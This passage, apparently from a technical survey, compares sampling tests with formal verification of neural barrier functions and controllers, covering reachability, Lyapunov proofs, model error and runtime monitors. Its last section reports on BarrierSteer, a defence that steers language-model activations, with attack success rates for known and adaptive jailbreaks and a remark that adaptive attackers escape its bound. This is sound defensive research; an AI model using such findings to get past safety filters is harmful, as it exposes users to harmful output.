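The figures also show the effects of network size and system size separately. The larger Darboux network took about 16 milliseconds per simplex, compared with about 1 millisecond for the networks with two layers of 64. This increase is manageable, and better hardware would reduce it. The number of simplices is harder to control. Cart-Pole has four state variables to Barrier 4's three and uses a network of the same size, but the program has to examine 119 times as many simplices. The systems differ in other ways too, so the extra variable may not account for the whole increase. Another increase of that size would bring the run time to about three days.

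*SEEV* took only 3.3 seconds for a larger ReLU network on the Darboux system, but it examined only the boundary. Vertovec and colleagues checked the condition with κ = 1 throughout the claimed safe set. They chose tanh activations because these consistently gave the largest invariant sets, and they consider a direct comparison with the ReLU methods uninformative.

#### What the proof covers

The formula that Vertovec and colleagues verify requires h < 0 at unsafe states in the region but omits the test on the region's faces. This matters for Barrier 2, whose second state variable changes at the rate −sin²(x₁) and so never increases. Any trajectory that starts with this variable below zero eventually leaves the region through the face at −2. The proof shows that trajectories from the claimed safe set avoid the obstacle while they remain in the region. The same linear bounds on h could also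 be used for the face test.

### Tighter bounds for larger problems

Looser bounds require more splitting, so much recent work tries to tighten the bounds on the gradient. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) derive linear bounds for the product of the gradient and the dynamics in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*. On several robot models, they verified 20 per cent more of the boundary than earlier methods and took less time in total. Their networks use ReLU, and Ren and colleagues object that the method treats the slope of a ReLU as a step from 0 to 1 and so lacks a rigorous proof at the kinks.

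Smooth activations avoid that problem, but their slopes are harder to bound. α,β-CROWN adds the chain rule to the expression as extra steps and bounds these like any others. This works for any activation it supports, but a general-purpose bound may be looser than one designed for a particular function. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, use the known shape of functions such as tanh to bound the gradient more tightly. They tested their method, LightCROWN, on an inverted pendulum, a vehicle controlled only by steering, and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Such a quadrotor normally has six state variables, two more than the cart and pole. LightCROWN raised the share of successful verifications to as much as 100 per cent and ran faster than existing methods based on bound propagation.

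## How sampling compares with formal verification of neural controllers

Many machines use a neural network as the controller, which computes the input from the state, rather than as the barrier. When the controller is fixed, each state has a single next state, so there is no need to check whether a suitable input exists. But the proof must account for how the network's output changes the state, which the network then reads to compute the next input. One method encloses every trajectory for a limited time. Another trains a second function alongside the controller and uses it to prove that the system settles.

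### Enclosing every trajectory

Closed-loop reachability analysis begins with a set of initial states, usually a box. A program computes a set that contains every state the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on up to a chosen time. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, every trajectory from the initial set is safe up to that time. This is the formal counterpart of a rollout test, and its result likewise applies to only one controller and one time horizon.

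The enclosures can grow even when the real trajectories converge. For example, a simple controller, u = (d − 2) − 2v, parks the car two metres from the wall, and a program simulates it in half-second steps. The distance still to go is e = d − 2. Each step replaces e with e − v/2 and v with e/2. If the car starts 3 to 4 metres from the wall at 0 to 1 m/s, the smallest possible e after k steps is 1/2^k, so the car never comes closer than two metres to the wall.

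A program that stores only a range for d and a range for v gets a different result. After one step, the ranges are 2.5 to 4 metres and 0.5 to 1 m/s. For the second step, the program combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, although only a car that started at 4 metres can have that speed. The error builds up, and after seven steps the ranges include positions 0.19 metres behind the wall.

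The remedy is to express each later state in terms of the starting state, as the formula 1/2^k does. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for neural controllers with linear bounds on both the network and the dynamics. Its program, CLIPPER, first tries the simple boxes and uses the bounds that take more computation at the steps where the boxes fail. It can also split the set of states at any step. With the same number of pieces, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting box.

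They tested CLIPPER on 12 standard problems. The table lists the eight whose safety or goal requirements hold.

| System | State variables | Controller's hidden layers | Time covered | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 of 100 | 20 s | 0.7 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 | 3 s | 3.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s | 79 s |
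| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 106 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 865 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | no proof |

None of the five other tools tested proved the last two either, although one of them, CORA, was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems.

The number of state variables explains only part of the difficulty. The two navigation controllers are the same size, but the one trained to resist small input changes took an eighth of the time to verify. The docking problem has only four variables, but its starting box is large and the requirement leaves little margin. At one corner of the box, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 and the speed limit is 0.403. The unicycle's starting box is only 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 in heading and speed.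 A proof that starts from such a small box covers far less than a barrier condition checked over a whole operating region.

### Proving that a controller settles

A Lyapunov function V can provide a guarantee with no time limit. If V falls along every trajectory in a set that the system cannot leave, the system approaches its rest point from every state in that set. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the system approaches that point.

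Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train the controller and V together in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They build on a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function that is 0 at the rest point and rises towards 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. One such function adds up the system's distance from rest over the whole trajectory and maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. Trajectories that never settle have an infinite total, so their value is 1.

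In the first stage, half the training states come from inside the current estimate of the region and half from outside it, and the training box expands to include the states that successful trajectories pass through. In the second stage, a gradient search looks for states where V does not decrease, and training then corrects these violations.

The proof uses two levels of V, c₁ < c₂. The verifier shows that V falls wherever its value is between them, and that the motion points inwards wherever the set V ≤ c₂ meets the faces of the box. So every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ enters the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. In the formally verified examples with two or four state variables, this inner set took up an estimated less than 0.1 per cent of the region of attraction, based on 50 million random states.

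For six problems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN finished in 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal took between two minutes and almost 11 hours. α,β-CROWN took 21 hours for a cart and pole, which has four variables, and 58 hours for a planar quadrotor, which has six. The quadrotor proof covered only a band of width 0.00001 above V = 0.2. This shows that the system never leaves the set V ≤ 0.2, as a barrier h = 0.2 − V would for this controller, but not that the quadrotor settles.

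For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, long gradient searches often still found states where V did not decrease. The controller was therefore tested by simulating more than a million trajectories from the set, all of which settled. If the starting states were independent draws, the zero-failure formula with β = 10⁻⁶ limits the failing fraction to about 14 in a million. In that case, the controller works from nearly every starting state, although V does not prove this.

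The difference between these two claims is clearer in the cart-and-pole and planar quadrotor experiments. When training stopped after the first stage, the controllers passed the rollout test in every run, but the gradient search still found counterexamples to V each time. Anyone relying on rollouts alone would have accepted all of those controllers, each with a V that violates its conditions.

Some designers shorten the proof by building part of it into the network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use networks whose form guarantees that the Lyapunov function V is positive away from the rest point, so they only have to prove that V decreases. They divide the region into cells, and in each cell a solver finds an upper bound on the change in V over one step. The solver uses a binary variable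 for every ReLU that could switch within the cell, so larger networks can make the proof much slower.

### Branch and bound as an adaptive grid

A grid check gives each cell the lower bound m(x_i) − Lr, with the same L and r everywhere. If branch and bound used this formula, it would just be a grid that is finer where the margin is small. A formal verifier also computes a new bound for each cell from the equations, so its proof does not depend on an assumed value of L.

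The cautious car barrier, h = d − v²/3 with κ = 1, shows how much this saves. In a cell with distances from d₁ to d₂ and speeds from v₁ to v₂, where v₁ ≥ 1, the smallest margin is

d₁ − v₂(v₂ − 1)/3

and the largest h is d₂ − v₁²/3. A cell passes if the first number is nonnegative or the second is negative.

The region is the same as in the grid check, 0 to 10 metres and 1 to 4 m/s. Its smallest margin is −4 and its largest h is 9.67, so the program has to split the region. The half beyond 5 metres has a smallest margin of 1 and passes without further splitting. If the program always halves the longer side, it finishes with 25 cells after examining 49. The largest of the 25 measures 5 metres by 3 m/s and the smallest about 0.31 metres by 0.375 m/s. The uniform grid needed about 4,000 points to reach the same conclusion.

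The bounds are exact in this example, but bounds for a neural network would be looser and require more splits. The small cells also lie mostly along the boundary of the claimed safe set, and the number needed to cover that boundary still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Some methods lie between the two. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses branch and bound with Taylor expansions and proven limits on the network's higher derivatives. Applied to the barrier margin, the simplest such bound on a ball of radius r around x₀ is

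m(x) ≥ m(x₀) − ‖∇m(x₀)‖r − ½Hr²,

where H limits how fast the gradient can change. At half a metre and 1 m/s, the cautious car barrier has a margin of 0.5. For r = 0.25, the grid's L of 2.54 gives a lower bound of −0.14, which leaves the question open. With H = 2/3, the Taylor bound is 0.22, so the whole ball passes.

### Four checks side by side

The table assumes that each check is carried out correctly, with fresh and independent samples for the two random tests.

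| Check | What a pass establishes | Knowledge of the dynamics | Growth with state variables | Growth with network size | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a proven L | The barrier condition holds at every state in the region | Velocities at the grid points and a proven L, which usually requires equations | Exponential | One gradient per point; looser bounds on L also require more points | A negative margin where h ≥ 0 is a counterexample; a margin between 0 and Lr leaves the question open |
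| Random states | With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of states are bad under the sampling distribution | Velocities at the sampled states | The number of samples stays the same, but a small claimed safe set takes longer to sample | One gradient per sample | The candidate is not a CBF, but the system may still be safe |
| Random rollouts | With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of starts lead to an unsafe state within time T under this controller | A simulator | The number of rollouts stays the same, but each step may take longer | One run of the controller per time step | This controller fails from that start in the simulator; another might not |
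| Formal verifier | The condition holds at every state in the region, or all trajectories from a starting set are safe until time T | Equations built from operations that the verifier supports | Exponential in the worst case | More time per cell and looser bounds; exponential in the worst case for exact methods | A counterexample refutes the condition; a timeout leaves the question open |

A simulator is enough for the random tests because each one checks a single state. To test the barrier condition there, the program can simulate the velocity at each corner of the input range, since the best input for systems of the form f(x) + g(x)u is always at a corner.

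A verifier needs bounds on the next state that hold for every current state in a cell, which an ordinary simulator cannot provide. According to the tutorial on α,β-CROWN by Li and colleagues, the user has to write the dynamics in operations that the verifier can bound. A compiled simulator hides its operations, and one that solves for contact forces iteratively may use operations that the verifier cannot bound.

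The designer can fit a model to the simulator's output and verify that instead. Samari and colleagues call this an indirect approach and warn that the mismatch between the model and the true system is hard to quantify. Without a bound on the mismatch, the proof covers only the fitted model. The method of Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga avoids fitting by measuring velocities directly, but it needs a known Lipschitz constant for the dynamics.

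A verifier can time out on a valid candidate, such as the exact car barrier, or an invalid one. It can time out on an invalid candidate if the only bad region is tiny and neither the search nor the bounds isolate it within the time limit. Akinwande and colleagues make the same point about reachability. The enclosure is larger than the true set of reachable states, so it can touch an unsafe state even if no trajectory reaches one.

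The scoring of the annual competition for neural network verifiers reflects this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned none for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

### Combining the two

A random test takes seconds and a proof can take days, so it makes sense to run the random test first. A candidate with bad states in 0.1 per cent of its claimed safe set has a probability of about 0.00005 of passing 10,000 random tests. Gradient searches can then find smaller bad regions, and only candidates that pass both tests go to the verifier. The Zubov method follows this order, with rollouts first, then gradient search, then formal proof. The rollouts mainly catch bad controllers, so the designer still needs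 to test the certificate itself before starting a long proof.

Sampling can also show that a requirement is impossible to prove because it is false. In the CLIPPER experiments, Akinwande and colleagues drew random starting states and found evidence that four of the 12 standard requirements do not hold for their discretised versions of the systems.

Searching for counterexamples can also help during the proof. When the verifier of Li and colleagues gets poor bounds on a cell, it searches that cell for a counterexample. If it finds one, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude that state and continues. The band between the two levels only shrinks, so the verifier does not need to recheck cells that have already passed. Earlier methods repeated the whole proof for each new pair of levels.

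If the verifier runs out of time, its proofs for the cells it has finished remain valid. Suppose those cells make up 99 per cent of the claimed safe set by volume. The designer can then hold the list of undecided cells fixed and draw 138,149 fresh states from them. If all pass, then with β = 10⁻⁶, at most one in 10,000 of the states in the undecided cells is bad, and so at most one in a million of the states in the whole set. The result is still statistical, but the bound is a hundred times smaller than if the same number of samples had been drawn from the whole set.

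Training can also make a network easier to verify. The bounds from α,β-CROWN change smoothly enough with the network's weights that an optimiser can raise them directly during training. The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports that, for a planar quadrotor, a network trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

Sampling can also help test a verifier. ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the outputs with the bounds it computed. An output outside those bounds reveals an error in the software.

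### Rare failures and small models

The strongest argument for proofs is that safety depends on rare events. To show by simulation alone that at most one start in a billion fails, with β = 10⁻⁶, a designer would need about 13.8 billion runs without a failure, which would take 160 days at a thousand runs per second. Even then, a fleet of machines may encounter the remaining failure cases more often than they occur under the sampling distribution. A proof covers every state in its region, including those that an unusual driver or a faulty planner would seek out.

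Sampling is useful because proofs still work only for small models. The hardest Lyapunov proof described above took more than two days for six state variables and established only invariance. For the 12-variable quadrotors, neither closed-loop reachability nor the Lyapunov method produced a proof, while rollouts required no special mathematics. A detailed simulator can also include motor delays, contact forces and sensor noise that the designer omitted to keep the equations manageable. If a machine's accidents come mainly from such effects, a million rollouts in that simulator may be better evidence than a proof about the simplified equations.

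Proofs also depend on assumptions about arithmetic, since many verification algorithms treat a network as if it used exact real numbers, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit may count as valid or invalid depending on how the software does the network's arithmetic. The 2026 competition therefore fixed the software versions. A tool lost no points if its counterexample missed an output limit by at most 0.0001, but such a counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. A designer can reduce this problem by having the verifier prove that the margin exceeds a small positive number larger than the possible rounding error.

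## When the model is wrong or the system leaves the region

A grid check, a random test and a formal proof all use equations or a simulator in place of the machine. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, a barrier can pass all three and still let the car hit the wall. With the exact barrier, h = d − v²/4, any shortfall in braking can cause a collision. A car that brakes at 1.9 m/s² instead of 2 needs 4.21 metres to stop from 4 m/s, but the barrier permits that speed 4 metres from the wall.

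### An error in the dynamics

Suppose the true velocity of the state differs from the modelled one by a vector of length at most w. The true h' then differs from the modelled h' by at most w times the length of the gradient of h. The barrier condition therefore holds for the real machine at x if, in the model,

m(x) ≥ w‖∇h(x)‖.

The input that achieves m(x) works for every error of this size, so the controller doesn't need to know the actual error.

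The cautious barrier, h = d − v²/3 with κ = 1, has a margin of at least v/3 in its claimed safe set, and its gradient has length √(1 + 4v²/9), so it tolerates a w of 0.28 at 1 m/s and 0.47 at 4 m/s. These figures allow for errors in any direction, including physically impossible errors that make the distance change at a rate other than −v. If only the braking can differ from the model, full braking still satisfies the condition as long as it delivers at least 1.5 m/s², which is 0.5 m/s² less than the model assumes.

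It therefore helps to bound each source of error separately. Lindemann and colleagues bound the errors in both f and g. The effect of the error in g grows with the size of the input, and a strong input can add more uncertainty than it adds to h'. So with a single input, the best choice may be zero instead of one of the limits, and a program that tries only the limits could reject a valid barrier.

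Each check can use the stricter inequality. A random test counts a state as bad when m < w‖∇h‖ and needs no extra samples. For a formal verifier, the tutorial by Li and colleagues treats the disturbance as additional variables that range over their own box. The proof then covers every disturbance in the box, but the verifier has more dimensions to split.

### Noisy estimates and held inputs

A filter usually works from an estimate of the state. Suppose the estimate is within η of the true state and, for the chosen input, h' + κh has Lipschitz constant L. To guarantee the barrier inequality at the true state, the filter must satisfy it at the estimate with a margin of at least Lη. This is the grid argument with the estimate in place of the grid point. For the cautious barrier at speeds from 1 to 4 m/s, full braking leaves enough margin if η is at most 0.066, which is also the grid's covering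 radius. That corresponds to simultaneous errors of about 5 centimetres in distance and 5 centimetres per second in speed.

Lindemann and colleagues use this allowance when a network estimates the state from camera images, and tested their method in the driving simulator CARLA. The theorem assumes the network's error stays within a bound for every image the car's camera may capture, so the guarantee can fail if a single unusual image causes a larger error.

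Timing causes a further error. The invariance theorem assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but a digital controller reads the state every T seconds and holds its input in between. Suppose a car is stationary 20 centimetres from the wall. Since v = 0, h' is zero for every input, and the exact barrier allows full acceleration. Holding that input for half a second would carry the car 25 centimetres, so it hits the wall.

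Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) derive several corrections in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*. One uses the fact that the state moves at most TΔ between readings if its speed never exceeds Δ. If h' + κh is at least LTΔ at each reading, the barrier condition holds until the next one. For the cautious barrier, their formulas give Δ = 4.47 and L = 5.18. Full braking then has enough margin at speeds from 1 to 4 m/s only if T is at most 14 milliseconds.

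Another correction uses the second derivative of h. If h' can fall at a rate of at most J while the controller holds an input, the requirement at each reading is

h' ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½TJ, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

For the car, J is 14/3, and full braking meets the requirement for T up to 0.14 seconds, ten times as long. This version keeps h nonnegative between readings but does not preserve the original barrier condition at every instant. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) also uses a second-order expansion, and covers constraints that the input affects only through higher derivatives.

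Discrete-time barriers have a different problem, because their condition constrains h at the readings but not between them. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) fixes this by adding a margin at least as large as the most h can change in T seconds. Without a margin, the system still stays in a slightly larger set, h ≥ −c, if the errors from holding the input are small enough, according to *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023). That is enough for safety if the designer has left a gap between h = 0 and the unsafe states.

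### When the machine visits other states

The argument that the system cannot leave the operating region also relies on the model. A gust of wind or a weak brake can carry the state outside the region. The filter then keeps computing inputs from values and gradients of h that nobody has checked. The designer needs a way to detect when the state has left the region and a fallback that does not depend on h.

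Comparing the state with the region's limits detects an exit only after it happens. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that warns earlier. It computes a set containing every state the system could soon reach and runs a formal verifier on that set alone. If the fallback needs H seconds and the monitor reads the state every τ seconds, the monitor looks ahead H + 2τ seconds and must finish each check within τ. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated satellite rendezvous.

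A grid along one trajectory needs exponentially fewer points than a grid over the whole region. But the monitor does not know the trajectory in advance, so it has to predict where the system could go and check that whole area. At 1 m/s the car needs half a second to stop. With readings every tenth of a second, the monitor looks ahead 0.7 seconds, in which the car could travel 1.2 metres and reach 2.4 m/s. At 4 m/s it looks ahead 2.2 seconds, in which the car could travel 13.6 metres. That is longer than the operating region, so the monitor saves little. The prediction also has to contain the system's true motion, which again requires a bound on the model's error.

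Even inside the region, a new driver, planner or task changes how often the machine visits each state. A guarantee for every state still holds after this change, provided the dynamics stay within the allowed error, but a bound ε on the fraction of bad states generally does not. If the new distribution is nowhere more than R times as dense as the sampling distribution, at most a fraction Rε of the visited states are bad. When the filter holds the car in the thin strip along the boundary, R is at least 10,000, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a bound of at least 1, which any fraction satisfies.

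The same formula applies to rollouts if the distribution of starting states changes but the controller does not.

### Disturbances with an unknown distribution

A worst-case bound w can make a filter very cautious when large disturbances are rare. The certification can instead sample the disturbances and allow a small probability of failure at each step. This probability is over disturbances, so allowing it differs from allowing the condition to fail at a small fraction of states. If the condition holds at every state with probability at least 1 − ε over a fresh, independent disturbance, it holds for k steps in a row with probability at least (1 − ε)^k.

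*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) applies this idea to a car following another. The unknown disturbance is the front car's acceleration. From 10,000 samples, the method computes a braking level q that the front car rarely exceeds, and the filter treats q as the worst case. The target was an 80 per cent chance of staying safe over ten steps, with 85 per cent confidence in the calibration.

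In the simulation the front car could brake at up to 8 m/s², but q averaged only 2.10. In 99.97 per cent of 10,000 trials, at least 80 per cent of the ten-step windows stayed safe. With the ordinary conformal quantile, whose error rate is correct only on average over calibration samples, q averaged 1.56 and 52.23 per cent of trials met the 80 per cent target. The exact binomial bound would give a q of about 1.64 from the same amount of data. Lee and colleagues' q is higher because they correct the quantile with a looser inequality.

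Ten steps last a tenth of a second in this experiment. Over ten seconds, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.8^100, which is practically zero. The guarantee also requires independent accelerations, but a driver who brakes hard at one instant is usually still braking hard a hundredth of a second later. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly cover such dependence or a change in the distribution.

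For other systems with known dynamics, *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) fits a barrier that satisfies the condition at every state for each sampled disturbance. With 20 adjustable weights, about 68,000 samples give ε = 0.001 at β = 10⁻⁶, and so a 90 per cent chance of staying in the set for 100 steps. Like other results from the scenario approach, the theorem requires a barrier linear in its weights.

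### Monitoring a barrier in use

A designer can also keep testing the barrier while the machine runs. If there is no randomness or measurement error, a single step that violates the barrier inequality proves that the current controller doesn't satisfy it. Under random disturbances, the value of even a valid barrier can fall at many steps, so a monitor has to accumulate evidence over many steps.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a runtime monitor for random systems with a fixed controller. The paper states its conditions for 1 − h. Rewritten for the barrier h, they require that h never exceeds 1, is zero or less at unsafe states, and does not fall on average from one step to the next. If h meets these conditions, a system that starts at x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least h(x₀).

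The monitor tracks a number M that starts at 1. After each step it multiplies M by

1 + λ(h_t − h_(t+1)),

so M grows when h falls. The monitor chooses λ before each step, raising it when h has recently been falling. A cap of 1/(1 − h_t) prevents M from becoming negative.

M behaves like the wealth of a gambler who bets that h will fall. If the barrier is valid, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never grows. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. With α = 5 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20, and a valid barrier triggers a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of runs. This bound is "anytime-valid", meaning that it holds however long the run lasts and however often someone checks M.

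Cao and colleagues ran the monitor 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. For two systems with valid barriers, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9 per cent. For two systems with invalid barriers, the alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent from 82 per cent of starting states in one system and 79 per cent in the other.

One of the invalid barriers was valid until the experimenters added a disturbance at step 100. With a higher threshold early in the run, 47 per cent of runs on that system triggered an alarm, although none became unsafe. On the other system, 42.9 per cent of runs became unsafe. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.7 per cent, so more than half of the unsafe runs left the safe set before any alarm.

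They also tested a robot arm with a learned policy and six deliberate faults, such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the monitor, and in 19 when an alarm stopped it. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault. To get earlier warnings, they set α to 10 per cent and lowered the threshold at the start of each run, which weakens the false-alarm bound to about 27 per cent. With a constant threshold, 40 runs left the workspace instead of 19. In some of the missed cases, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm.

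The cap on λ helps explain why direct exits are hard to detect. While h only falls, M cannot exceed (1 − h_t)/(1 − h_0). If h starts at 0.9, M is at most 10 when h reaches zero, which is below the threshold of 20. A valid barrier with h = 0.9 allows up to a 10 per cent chance of leaving the safe set, so one such exit is not enough evidence to reject it at the 5 per cent level.

An alarm is evidence that h falls on average somewhere under the present dynamics and controller. It doesn't show whether the dynamics changed or the barrier was wrong from the start, nor does it show that an accident is near. A run without an alarm doesn't validate the barrier, because the run may not have visited the states where the barrier fails. The false-alarm bound applies to each run separately, so 1,000 runs with a valid barrier could produce 50 false alarms on average.

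A similar test can be used to choose the margin for model error. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) measure how far h falls short of the model's prediction at each step. In their example, M grows by 5 per cent when the shortfall is within a proposed margin and drops by 45 per cent otherwise. After 62 steps in a row within the margin, M passes 20. The test then supports the claim that, at some past time, the chance of exceeding the margin was below 10 per cent.

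To use that margin now, the controller needs a bound on how much the chance of exceeding it can have risen since, and a larger fallback margin that is known to be safe. In a simulated maze, the robot used on average 52 per cent of the fallback margin with the tightest bounds and 97 per cent with the crudest. The experiment allowed a 30 per cent chance of exceeding the margin at each step, which is too high to guarantee safety over a long trip.

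### A barrier inside a language model

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barriers to text generation. Its method, BarrierSteer, uses the activations in one layer of a language model as the state, which changes with each new token. A person or a classifier labels whole responses as harmful or harmless, and the activations at every token get the same label as the response. A network learns to output h ≥ 0 for activations labeled harmless and h < 0 for those labeled harmful. If the next step would violate the barrier inequality, the program changes the activations just enough to satisfy it.

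The assumed dynamics are x' = u with no limit on u, because the program can overwrite the activations. In this model, any h with a nonzero gradient satisfies the barrier condition, so sampling the margin would reveal almost nothing. It is more important to check whether h is negative at the harmful states.

Tran and colleagues tested four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful response.

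| Model | Nine known attacks, original | With BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, original | With BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 24.8 |

The training data also came from the nine known attacks, but with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack appeared only in the test, and it optimised its prompts against the defended model. In a separate experiment on Qwen2-1.5B, a combination of 14 barriers, one for each category of risk, reduced harmful responses from 22.77 to 0.86 per cent. General-knowledge scores barely changed for most models, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on a mathematics test fell from 24.9 to 13.0 per cent.

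A sampled certificate could bound the share of responses that a given classifier would label harmful, for prompts drawn from a fixed source. The test for the known attacks used 80 new harmful requests. If these were independent draws and none led to a harmful response, the bound would be 3.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Trying nine attacks on the same 80 requests does not produce 720 independent samples. The bound would not apply to an attacker who searches for prompts that work, as the adaptive results for Gemma-2-9B illustrate.

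Errors in the labels weaken the bound further. If the classifier misses a tenth of harmful responses, the true share of harmful responses can be as high as ε/0.9. To estimate the miss rate, people have to check responses from the steered model, whose failures may differ from those in the classifier's training data.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tightens its barrier constraint to allow for bounded errors in the intervention, much as the car's margin allows for errors in the dynamics. The tighter constraint keeps the inequality for h satisfied while the activations stay in the region where the assumptions hold, but it cannot correct an h that misclassifies harmful text.

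A claim about every harmful state would need a definition of harm that applies to activations. For the car, d < 0 identifies every collision, but the language model has only labelled responses, and even the innocuous opening words of a harmful response count as unsafe examples. A formal verifier could prove that h is negative throughout a box of activations, but nobody can specify a set of boxes that contains all the harmful states. Tran and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on the barriers capturing the intended property, and claim no worst-case guarantee for the generated text.
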